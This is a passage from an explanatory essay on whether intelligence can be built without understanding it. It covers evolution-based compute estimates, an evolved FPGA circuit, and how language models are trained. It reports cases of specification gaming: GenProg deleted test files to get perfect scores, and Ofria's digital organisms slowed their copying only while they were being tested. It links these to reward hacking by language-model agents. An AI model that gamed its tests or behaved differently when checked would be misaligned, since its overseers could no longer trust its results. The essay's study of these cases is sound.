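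The evolutionary argument is strongest if any such step came early. If seven hard steps were scattered over Earth's history and one happened very recently, the chance that another fell within the last 6 million years, after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, is under 1%. Engineers already have computers, so steps such as the origin of life or of many-celled bodies don't matter to them, but the origin of neurons might. Shulman and Bostrom also raise the possibility that nervous systems evolve easily, but that the first kind to appear usually takes over and can only rarely evolve into a human brain. The model would miss this, and although the evidence rules out many ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, it doesn't rule out this one.

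### The price of a billion years

Even if intelligence was not hard to evolve, people may not have enough computing power to repeat the process. Evolution did not produce intelligence by trying every possibility. The computer scientist Eric Baum very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth, and even 10^40 candidates are only enough to try every string of about 133 bits. But each creature had a nervous system or a body to test, and running such tests takes much more computing than generating candidates.

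Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons, in four steps:

1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. Giving each as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, makes 10^24 neurons.
2. Other animals might raise the total to 10^25.
3. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP for each second of simulated time. A realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million, and a more detailed one 1,000 to 10,000 times as many again. Models that treat groups of neurons together might need only a hundredth or a thousandth as much as the simple one.
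4. Compressing a billion years of evolution into one year of computing multiplies the speed by 10^9.

They give the result as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. The top of the range is right, because 10^25 neurons at about 10^10 FLOP per second each, speeded up by 10^9, make 10^44. The bottom doesn't follow from their figures. The cheapest model they mention takes about 1 FLOP per second per neuron, which gives

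10^25 × 1 × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP per second,

a thousand times the number they print. The correction helps their argument. They wrote that even a century of progress in computer chips would not close the gap, starting from the fastest machine of the time, which performed 10^16 FLOP per second. At their rate of one factor of ten every 6.7 years, a century adds about fifteen factors of ten. This would just about reach 10^31, but would fall short of 10^34 by a factor of 1,000.

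Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers could manage with far less computing than this, because natural selection is an inefficient way to look for intelligence:

- It doesn't select only for intelligence. Much of it goes into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites.
- It may reject a cleverer brain because of its costs in food and slow growth, especially where animals die too young to profit from learning.
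- Populations get stuck with designs that no small change can improve. An engineer could notice this, or set a series of gradually harder tests.
- The same lethal mutations keep recurring, and selection makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.

Nobody knows how much an engineer could save by avoiding all this. For all they knew, Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Applied to the corrected range, these savings would leave the following speeds:

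| Saving | Cheapest neuron model | Most detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^34 FLOP per second | 10^44 |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10^29 | 10^39 |
| 10 | 10^24 | 10^34 |
| 25 | 10^9 | 10^19 |

The largest supercomputers perform about 10^18 FLOP per second. An ordinary processor would be enough if engineers could reduce the computation by 25 orders of magnitude and use the least demanding model, but with a reduction of only 5 orders, no machine that anyone is planning would come close. The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends almost entirely on the size of this reduction, which is unknown, and Shulman and Bostrom themselves doubted that engineers could make it large enough.

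### How fast selection gains information

Evolution's speed depends partly on sex. Shulman and Bostrom cite the physicist David MacKay, who calculated upper limits on what natural selection can achieve with and without sexual reproduction. He found that *recombination*, the mixing of two parents' genes, speeds up selection in proportion to the square root of the genome's length. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay relied on this result.

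A rough version of the calculation assumes a large population whose genomes have a million bits each, about half of them correct. Fitness is the number of correct bits, the same score as in the puzzle of the twenty hidden bits. In each generation, the less fit half of the population dies and the rest have children.

With recombination, each child gets every bit from one parent or the other at random. The right bits are then spread through the population like the heads in a million coin tosses, so the number per genome has a standard deviation of

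√1,000,000 / 2 = 500.

Killing the worse half of the population raises the average number of correct bits by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 400 bits. The next generation inherits this gain, and mixing the genes again produces new variation for selection to work on. The variation shrinks as more bits become correct, but the whole search still takes only about 2,000 generations.

Without recombination, two good mutations in different individuals can't come together in one descendant. New variation comes only from new mutations, and once most bits are right, most mutations do harm. If the mutation rate is low, there is little variation to select from, and if it is high, the damage cancels the gain. Even at the best rate, the population typically gains less than one bit per generation and needs about a million generations. In a genome four times as long, the search would take about four million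 generations without recombination and about 4,000 with it, which doubles the advantage of recombination.

MacKay's result depends on every bit adding to fitness separately. Friedberg's instructions didn't contribute separately, so mixing two of his programs could easily have destroyed a combination that worked. The result also can't be used to reduce the computation needed to repeat evolution on Earth, because many of our ancestors reproduced sexually and Yudkowsky's estimate, which he took from Earth's history, already includes the benefit. But engineers can choose how to mix genomes and how strongly to select, so they may be able to gain information faster than animals did.

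### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made another estimate of evolution's computing in a 2020 report on when *transformative AI* might arrive. She used the term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, then asked when somebody could afford it. She based the estimates on biology and called them *biological anchors*.

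For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one was roughly as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, whose nervous system she credited with 10^4 FLOP per second. Together they perform 10^25 FLOP per second. Neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds, so the total is

10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP.

This is close to Shulman and Bostrom's corrected minimum of 10^34 FLOP per second for one year, or about 3 × 10^41 FLOP. The agreement is mildly reassuring about the neuron count, although both calculations use the same basic method.

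Cotra gave the evolution anchor little weight. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on computing, lists her anchors like this:

| What the anchor compares training with | Typical estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human life up to the age of 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| A brain-sized network, judged on short tasks | 10^32 | 15% |
| A brain-sized network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
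| A brain-sized network, judged on medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| A brain-sized network, judged on long tasks | 10^37 | 20% |
| All animal nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |

She assigned the other 10% to the possibility that all these estimates are much too low. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

The largest published estimate of the computing behind any one AI system was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP as of September 2025. The evolution anchor is larger by a factor of

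10^41 / (5 × 10^26) = 2 × 10^14,

or 200 trillion. Cotra allowed for better methods to reduce the anchor eventually to 10^36 FLOP, which would still be two billion times the 2025 figure. Nobody is about to repeat the computation of animal evolution at that price.

### Does the simulation need a world?

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere objects that Cotra counted only the neurons and left out the environment in which animals evolved. What a neuron does depends on what the animal sees and touches, just as a program that learns Go needs a board as well as a network. Sempere estimated that the computer game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, and thought that simulating a realistic planet with an atmosphere might take far more than any supercomputer can provide.

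Cotra's report had already argued that environments made of text, images or sound take very little computing to supply, and that networks that play video games use roughly as much computing as the games themselves. She expected the network to use most of the computing even in a rich simulated world, but said she was not confident about this.

Who is right depends largely on whether the animals share a world. Running one Minecraft world for 10^16 seconds takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible beside Cotra's total of 10^41. Running a separate Minecraft world for each of 10^21 worms would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or fifty million times that total. For a single shared planet, doubling Cotra's total would allow another 10^25 FLOP per second for the environment. That is about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second for each 10 m by 10 m square of the Earth's surface, roughly what a good graphics card provides.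 This might be plenty for creatures the size of a dog but would be very crude for a square full of worms. Sempere's objection shows that 10^41 is not a safe upper limit, but Cotra may still be right about an environment that engineers design to need little computation.

The blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* makes a more basic objection to counting only neurons. An animal's neurons do the learning during its life, so it makes sense to count them for that. But natural selection changes DNA, and a heart or a liver affects survival just as a brain does, so the post argues for counting what every molecule did. It assumes one operation per second per atom, 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, and a million times as many atoms for everything else. Over 10^16 seconds, these figures give 10^60 operations, though the post prints 10^70.

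This seems right as an account of what evolution did, but it is less convincing as an estimate of what an engineer would have to do, because testing whether a program can reason doesn't require simulating a liver. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* makes the same point about the molecules that supply cells with energy, which a simulation can leave out because computers run on electricity. If simulating all the molecules were necessary, the computation required would rule out evolving an AI but not other ways of building one.

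Ahuja and Schmidt collect these and other criticisms in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Ege Erdil, one of the critics they cite, argued that the selection effect could raise the anchor by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10^47, because Earth may have been lucky. Marius Hobbhahn thought the anchor deserved a weight of only 3%, because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

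Erdil also estimated 10^45 FLOP from energy. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he took the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and converted it to FLOP using the theoretical minimum energy needed for computing. Ahuja and Schmidt thought no animal comes near that minimum, so they redid the calculation with the efficiency of a human brain, which gave 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and with that of a whole human body, which gave 2 × 10^40. Both are slightly below Cotra's number.

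The figures in this apparent independent confirmation don't fit the description of the calculation. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and Cotra estimates that it performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, which is 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, 6 × 10^40 FLOP takes about 10^27 joules, which the Sun delivers to the Earth in roughly two centuries. The calculation must either leave out nearly all the sunlight of the last billion years or use very different rates, and until we know which, its agreement with Cotra is weak evidence.

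### What the estimates left out

Yudkowsky (2021) thought the whole method was mistaken. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he imagines an argument with Moravec in 1988. The real Moravec estimated that a brain performs 10^13 operations per second, predicted that supercomputers would be this fast by about 2010, and expected strong AI around then. Supercomputers reached that speed well before 2010, but strong AI did not arrive with them.

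Yudkowsky explains the failure by separating three things: the computing power available, people's knowledge of cognition and algorithms, and the computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot the first on a graph, but almost nothing was known about the third, and that was enough to ruin the forecast. On this view, intelligence doesn't require a fixed amount of computing, because builders who know more need less. Yudkowsky is confident that people who really knew what they were doing could build a human-level mind that used less computing than a brain does. Brains have to make up for slow neurons by running huge numbers of them in parallel, and they use about half a million times more energy than physics requires.

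He also tested Cotra's approach on the past. If better methods only halve the computing needed for a task every few years, researchers using 2006 methods should have been able to match the best Go programs of 2016 with 8 to 16 times as much computing. He considered this plainly false, because no affordable amount of extra computing would have made up for what they did not yet know.

This is the economy claim again, in a better form than his remark about a Moon-sized computer. It doesn't show that Cotra's anchor is useless, because a defender can say that the anchor is a rough upper limit and that new ideas will only bring the date forward. An imaginary Open Philanthropy researcher makes this reply in Yudkowsky's essay, and Yudkowsky grants that it is partly fair. But the anchor is an upper limit only if the method would work with that much computation, and the selection effect and the computation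 needed for environments both cast doubt on whether 10^41 FLOP would be enough.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten looks back at the forecast and gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP. This is wrong, since Epoch AI's summary and the passage of Cotra's report that Sempere quotes both give 10^41. Alexander's number matches Erdil's energy estimate, but he doesn't explain where it comes from. The error doesn't affect his conclusions, because he finds that removing the highest and lowest anchors barely changes the forecast.

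Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress mattered far more. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but according to the data Alexander cites, they made it three times as efficient each year. The computing used in the largest training runs also grew by a factor of 3.6 a year. The combined improvement was about 10.7 times a year, whereas Cotra's figures and those of a later version of her model implied a combined rate of about 3.6. With the corrected growth rates, the later model predicts human-level AI in about 2030 instead of the 2040s.

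Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her chief source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 system fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could work directly on improving results on the image test. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet used up the easy improvements.

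Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was partly right. The major change of method that he read Yudkowsky as predicting had not happened by early 2026, and larger training runs had kept producing fairly predictable gains. But Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, and that a forecast can fail because it misjudges how quickly people learn. Tripling efficiency every year multiplies it by 243 in five years. Researchers achieved this gain by finding better ways to train networks, without a theory of how the trained networks think.

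## An evolved electronic circuit that its maker could not explain

Nobody has the computing power to repeat the evolution of animals, but a desktop PC is enough to evolve something small. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used one to evolve an electronic circuit that tells two audio tones apart. His paper *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1997) reports that the circuit worked, although he could not fully explain how.

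Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by changing the bits in the chip's memory. The chip is a grid of 64 × 64 cells. The bits determine what each cell does with the signals from its four neighbours and what it passes on to them. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner, and the 1,800 bits that specify it, 18 per cell, were the genome. No setting could damage the chip, so the PC could try any string.

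The input was a square wave, a voltage that jumps between high and low, repeating either 1,000 or 10,000 times a second (1 or 10 kHz). Thompson wanted a steady 5 volts at the output for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, because the circuit could have counted the ticks in each wave. He provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell passes a signal on in less than five billionths of a second, so even a signal that went through all hundred cells in turn would take less than half a millionth of a second. One cycle of the faster tone lasts 200 times as long.

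The search went like this:

1. The PC generates fifty random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loads each string into the chip, which then receives ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in random order.
3. An electronic integrator adds up the output voltage during each burst, and the PC turns the ten readings into a score.
4. The PC copies the best string unchanged into the next generation. It makes the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, often splicing two together, and changes 2.7 bits per string on average.

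The fitness function was

fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |.

A circuit therefore scores well if its average outputs for the two tones are very different. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so it doesn't matter which tone produces the high voltage.

Thompson had to learn something about the task before he could write this rule. In earlier experiments, he scored only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 1 from a 0, and those experiments failed. Averaging the voltage rewarded small improvements, much as counting correct bits does in the puzzle of the twenty hidden bits. The constants k₁ and k₂, both close to 1/30,600, also mattered. When he set both to 1, small quirks of the measuring equipment gave a positive score to useless circuits that copied the input to the output, and the population could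 not evolve beyond them. He therefore chose values that gave copying a score of zero.

The best circuit in the population changed as follows:

| Generation | Output |
|---|---|
| First | 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with very strange waveforms |
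| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz but with rapid flickering |
| 3,500 | Correct for both, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct for both, without spikes |

Thompson stopped the run after about 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. The PC had tested about 250,000 candidates out of 2^1800, or roughly 10^542, possible strings. The run itself took none of his time, since he was busy with another project. This is a small counterexample to the economy claim, at least for a task where a machine can score each candidate in five seconds.

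### Cells connected to nothing

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program *clamp* them one at a time, fixing each cell's output at 0 or 1. If the circuit then performed worse, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped. Only 32 of the hundred cells were necessary.

Some of these 32 cells had no wired path through which to affect the output. One cell's own result was not connected to anything, although the cell also carried two signals for its neighbours. Holding that result at a fixed value still made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suggested that such cells might influence the others through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

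The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip's case stayed within about five degrees of 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong voltage for a small fraction of the time. This is to be expected, because a circuit without a clock can measure time only by the speed of its own components, which varies with temperature.

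Finally, he loaded the last generation into a different corner of the same chip. The former champion's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the circuits were working perfectly again.

These oddities all arose because Thompson scored what each circuit did on one physical chip. Digital circuit designers treat every voltage as a 0 or a 1, and follow rules that keep this simplification accurate. They can then understand a large circuit as smaller parts that affect each other only in known ways. Without such rules, Thompson pointed out, a designer would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in the system. The PC needed no equations, because it measured the behaviour of real circuits. It favoured any change that raised the score, whether the improvement came from logic,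 from a stray interaction between neighbouring cells or from a peculiarity of that piece of silicon.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* similarly argues that circuits tested in the real world can use regularities in their surroundings that nobody specified. Circuits evolved on more recent chips also depend on physical details. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator, a circuit that produces regular pulses, and copied it to three other chips of the same model. Two of them gave no measurable output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency.

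### Taking the circuit apart

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to explain the tone circuit in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999). They asked in the subtitle whether we need to understand bizarre circuits that work, and they had a practical reason to think we do. Some simple circuits behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change, and a fitness test that lasts a few seconds would never reveal this.

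They first assumed that the cells were ordinary logic gates, which let them draw a diagram with three parts, A, B and C. Parts A and B contain loops that could keep track of time by circulating a signal, but whenever the input is high, certain gates block all these loops. (An AND gate with one input at 0, for example, outputs 0 whatever its other input is.) A and B then stop changing within 20 billionths of a second, and C holds the output at its last value.

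The high half of each wave lasts 500 millionths of a second for the 1 kHz tone and 50 millionths for the 10 kHz tone. Throughout that time the circuit seems to do nothing. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the input drops, the output takes the right value for the length of the pulse that has just ended. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they checked it in several ways:

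- They measured the chip's power consumption, which fell to its resting level during the pulse.
- They connected internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time, and saw no activity in any of the loops.
- They designed a detector for pulses too short to see from outside, and it found none.
- They simulated the circuit on a computer and rebuilt it from separate chips. Neither version could tell the tones apart.

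The failed copies suggested that the timing relied on something in the original chip that the logic diagram left out. Thompson and Layzell found more evidence of this in the first of the circuit's ancestors to respond to frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed, although the two had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed only details such as where a cell got an input it didn't use.

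Thompson and Layzell concluded that the length of a pulse leaves some physical trace in part A. The trace affects how A oscillates in the first 100 billionths of a second after the pulse, and B and C turn this difference into a steady output. They could reproduce this last stage in simulation. They also worked out that the unconnected cells, which lie next to or on the routes of the signals leaving A, fine-tune those signals' delays. But they could not identify the trace. They ruled out several explanations, including heat produced by the circuit, and guessed that a small unintended store of electric charge slowly filled or emptied during the pulse.

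They could explain the mechanisms of B and C, but not the timing on which everything else depends. They could still answer their practical question, because a high input returns the whole circuit to the same fixed state at least a thousand times a second, so a fault is very unlikely to build up over hours. People can therefore build something before they understand it, and even an incomplete explanation can support a useful prediction that brief tests could not.

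Analysing the circuit also took a lot of work, though it had only 32 cells. A large neural network has vastly more parts, but in one respect it should be easier to study. Its numbers fully determine what it computes, whereas the behaviour of Thompson's circuit depends on the physical chip as well as on the 1,800 bits of its evolved genome.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Thompson's circuit did what he wanted by unexpected means, but other searches have found candidates that score well without doing what anyone wanted. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes an attempt to evolve circuits that oscillated at a chosen frequency. The circuits that scored well ran at a multiple of that frequency, which the scoring system registered as the right one, just as a fast wheel can seem to turn slowly on film.

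*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many such stories from the researchers involved. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he scored their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over. Falling turned a tall body's potential energy into speed, and some creatures somersaulted to go further. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before he began to measure.

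GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores them by how many tests they pass. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and with nothing left to compare, the tests gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

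In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes that stop aircraft when they land on a ship. A good program had to stop the aircraft without putting too much stress on it or its pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, which made him suspicious. They applied a force too large for the simulator to store. Numbers above the simulator's limit started again from zero, as a four-digit mileage counter goes from 9999 to 0000, so it sometimes recorded the enormous force as zero and scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

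AI safety researchers call this kind of result *reward hacking*, and it also happens with agents built on language models. In these three cases the computer applied the rule exactly as written, but the rule left out something that seemed too obvious to mention. Some of the problems took more understanding to discover than others. Anyone who watched Sims's creatures could see that they weren't walking, but Feldt had to trace an error in a simulator.

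The collection cannot show how often this happens, because people don't submit stories about experiments that went as planned. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" selection. They believe the most common surprise in the field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended, but they left it to others to measure how common surprises are. Anecdotes can also become exaggerated when they are retold. Lehman and colleagues include Thompson's circuit and write that it worked only at the specific temperature of his laboratory, but Thompson found that it worked perfectly over a ten-degree range.

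### Testing on more than one chip

One response to these problems is that the tests were too narrow. If a circuit fails on other chips because it was tested on only one, the experimenter can test it on several. Thompson planned to do this with about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could all run at once, so the search would take no longer.

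He and Layzell tried a version with four chips, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). Silva and Floriano (2009), two students at the University of São Paulo, summarised the experiment in a presentation. The task was again to distinguish 1 kHz from 10 kHz, but this time a clock was available to any cell that evolved to use it. The PC loaded each candidate into all four chips and gave it the lowest of its four scores:

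F = min(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄).

Using the minimum rather than the average prevented a circuit from making up for failure on one chip by doing well on the other three. According to Silva and Floriano, the resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and withstood changes in temperature, but nobody could explain exactly why it worked.

Thompson and Layzell made a circuit more reliable by improving the tests, without first working out how it operated, which counts against a strict version of the control claim. Evolved hardware has also had practical uses, and Garvie and colleagues mention antennas, image compression and circuits that detect their own faults. They report that the self-checking circuits, some of which were Garvie's own work, beat the best published designs by several orders of magnitude.

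But varied tests help only if candidates behave in the tests as they do elsewhere. Another story in the collection shows how selection can undermine that condition. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then began to rise.

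Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied themselves quickly everywhere else. This required no planning, because he had deleted the mutants that copied themselves quickly in both places, which left room for any that were fast only outside the test.

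He then varied the test by drawing its inputs at random from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but the speeds kept rising. Some of the time, the organisms now skipped the tasks that sped up their copying. One that skipped them half the time had an even chance of looking slow during the test, and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds down each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

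## Large language models: capable systems built without a theory of intelligence

Thompson's evolved circuit did one small task that he had specified exactly, while large language models do thousands that nobody specified. Their makers can also explain far less about how the models work than Thompson could about his circuit. This makes large language models the best test so far of whether people must understand intelligence before they can build it.

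A language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and calculates a probability for every *token* (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which a computer repeats these steps on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the Web:

1. It feeds a passage into the network, which gives each possible next token a probability.
2. It looks up the token that really came next and counts the error as log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the network gave that token.
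3. It uses gradient descent to adjust the parameters.

If the network gives "Paris" a probability of one quarter after "The capital of France is", the error is 2 bits. If later training raises the probability to one half, the error falls to 1 bit. This is the same quantity as the second term in the formula for minimum message length, so pretraining rewards a network for finding regularities that make human writing shorter to record. These include facts, such as the name of a capital, and skills, such as addition, which lets the network predict the last line of a worked sum with less error.

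Developers then use *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a person or a program scores them. Training makes the tokens in the better answers more likely. In its simplest form, this method gives every token in a successful answer the same credit, which is nearly as crude as Friedberg's scoring of instructions. The method works because the model is already pretrained. A network that chose at random from 50,000 tokens would write a particular 100-token answer about once in 10^470 attempts, so in practice it would never receive a reward. A pretrained model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts receives enough rewards to learn from.

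### The price of a billion derivatives

Gradient descent requires the *partial derivative* of the error with respect to each parameter, which measures how much a slight change in that parameter would alter the error. The computer calculates all these derivatives by working backwards from the error, a method called backpropagation.

Take a network with only two parameters. It multiplies its input, 3, by the first parameter, 2, and gets 6. It multiplies this by the second parameter, 4, and gets 24. The right answer is 20, and the error is the square of the difference, 16. Now work backwards:

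- A tiny increase in the output raises the error by 8 times as much, because the slope of a square is twice the difference.
- The output changes 6 times as fast as the second parameter, so that parameter's derivative is 8 × 6 = 48.
- The output changes 4 times as fast as the middle value, which changes 3 times as fast as the first parameter. That parameter's derivative is 8 × 4 × 3 = 96.

The computer calculates the 8 once and uses it for both parameters. In a large network, it likewise calculates each unit's effect on the error once and uses the result for every connection into that unit.

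Suppose a network has a billion parameters. To process one token, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2 billion FLOP. The backward pass uses each parameter twice, once to carry the effect on the error back to earlier units and once to find the parameter's own derivative. It therefore costs about as much as two forward passes, and the total is 6 billion FLOP. If the computer instead changed one parameter at a time and ran the network again to see what happened, it would need a billion runs, or 2 × 10^18 FLOP. The ratio is

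(2 × 10^18) / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 330 million.

A computer that performs 10^18 FLOP per second would take about 100 minutes to process a trillion tokens of text with backpropagation, but 63,000 years if it tested each parameter separately.

Evolutionary search avoids this problem by changing many parameters at once. But with a billion parameters, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the best one. A random step typically moves the network only about a 40,000th as far in the best direction as a gradient step of the same length. The rest of the movement is sideways and usually does harm, so random steps also have to be much smaller. The disadvantage shrinks if only a few directions affect the score, but nobody can count on that at the start of training.

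Backpropagation therefore saves a huge amount of computation because people understood calculus and the search process, and they didn't need to know anything about how people think. This complicates the economy claim, because a builder can get much of the benefit of understanding without a theory of intelligence.

Another part of the saving came from the training text. The largest training runs use a tiny fraction of the computing in Cotra's evolution anchor, but they start from the writings of people whose brains natural selection had already produced. A defender of the necessity claim could say that these writings supplied the understanding. They supplied knowledge of many subjects, but without a theory of the mind that learns them. People who write physics textbooks understand physics, but they don't know how their brains do physics, and their books don't explain it.

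### What the builders knew

The builders of language models know every operation the network performs. Most use the transformer, an architecture from 2017. At each position in the text, a transformer calculates how relevant each earlier position is and combines information from those positions accordingly. The builders also know how to keep training stable for very large networks.

They can even predict the average error before they train a model. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that the error fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing, provided that they also chose a suitable network size and had enough text. Approximately,

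error ∝ C^−0.05,

where C is the amount of computing. Ten times as much computing lowers the error by about 11%, and halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much. Nobody derived the exponent from a theory of language. Like the Wrights' tables, the curve records measurements well enough for an engineer to plan with.

But the curve does not show which abilities a model will have or how they will work. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist and pioneer of neural networks, who wrote in 2023 that something was happening that "was not expected even a few years ago". He compared it to a talking space alien suddenly appearing, and asked what kind of intelligence it had, if not the human kind. Researchers could forecast a model's error to within a few per cent without knowing what algorithms it had learned, and they have since worked out only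 some of them.

### The necessity claim in 2026

Large language models have become very capable. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026).

ARC-AGI-3 tests something quite different from mathematics, which might be a special case. Its small interactive games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.50% for the models available at the test's release in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% under its standard conditions and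 99.9% with software OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

Open-ended research is harder to score and seems to be harder for the models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

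If intelligence means the ability to solve a wide range of unfamiliar problems that people need intelligence to solve, the necessity claim is false. Someone who takes it to mean everything a human mind can do may still say that no one has built it. That use of the word is reasonable, but it makes the claim much less interesting than it was in 2008, when it seemed to rule out far less capable machines. Language models don't refute the weaker claim that builders must understand something, because their makers understood the search process they used very well, just as the Wrights understood wings.

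### Were the essays of 2007 and 2008 wrong?

The success of language models started a long argument about Yudkowsky's essays. Critics point out that a language model combines two of the plans he mocked in his parable of artificial addition: learning from text on the Web and training a neural network without understanding it. In 2008 he also omitted neural networks on a supercomputer from the proposals he thought would eventually work.

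One critic explains well where Yudkowsky's parable went wrong. Language is far more complicated than arithmetic, so reading the Web is a very roundabout way to learn to add. But language and the ability to generalise from examples are parts of what people call intelligence, so learning them may be a fairly direct way to get the rest. Yudkowsky's comparison works only if intelligence has a core that is simpler than language, as arithmetic is. Such a core may still exist, but people built capable language models without finding it first.

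Some of his defenders reply that he attacked only the analogy between neural networks and brains, and never said the networks would fail. This is correct about the logic of the 2008 essays, but it makes them sound more neutral than they were. In a comment from that period he wrote, "I'm no fan of neurons."

Others say he meant networks with a fixed algorithm, not networks that learn new algorithms through training. This is hard to believe, because the network he compared to a voodoo doll was trained by backpropagation.

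A more interesting defence is that gradient descent, not people, builds language models, and that it needs enormous amounts of text and computing because it understands nothing. On this reading, the models confirm that building without understanding takes vast resources. But if gradient descent is the builder, then a builder with no understanding has produced a capable system, which refutes the necessity claim. The defence supports the economy claim better, although it has the same gap as Yudkowsky's own version, because nobody knows what resources the alternative would have required.

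A language model can add correctly without anyone learning from it what addition is. Some defenders of Yudkowsky's parable think this was its real point, because the parable was about how to stop being confused. They are right that the insight he wanted is still missing. But he also wrote that an idea won't work until you know it will, and language models are a counterexample.

The best defence of Yudkowsky concerns control. He also warned in 2008 that nobody could count on a good outcome from an AI they didn't understand, and the models' abilities don't refute this. The critics are right about what he expected to work, but his worry about opaque systems never depended on that expectation.

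### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

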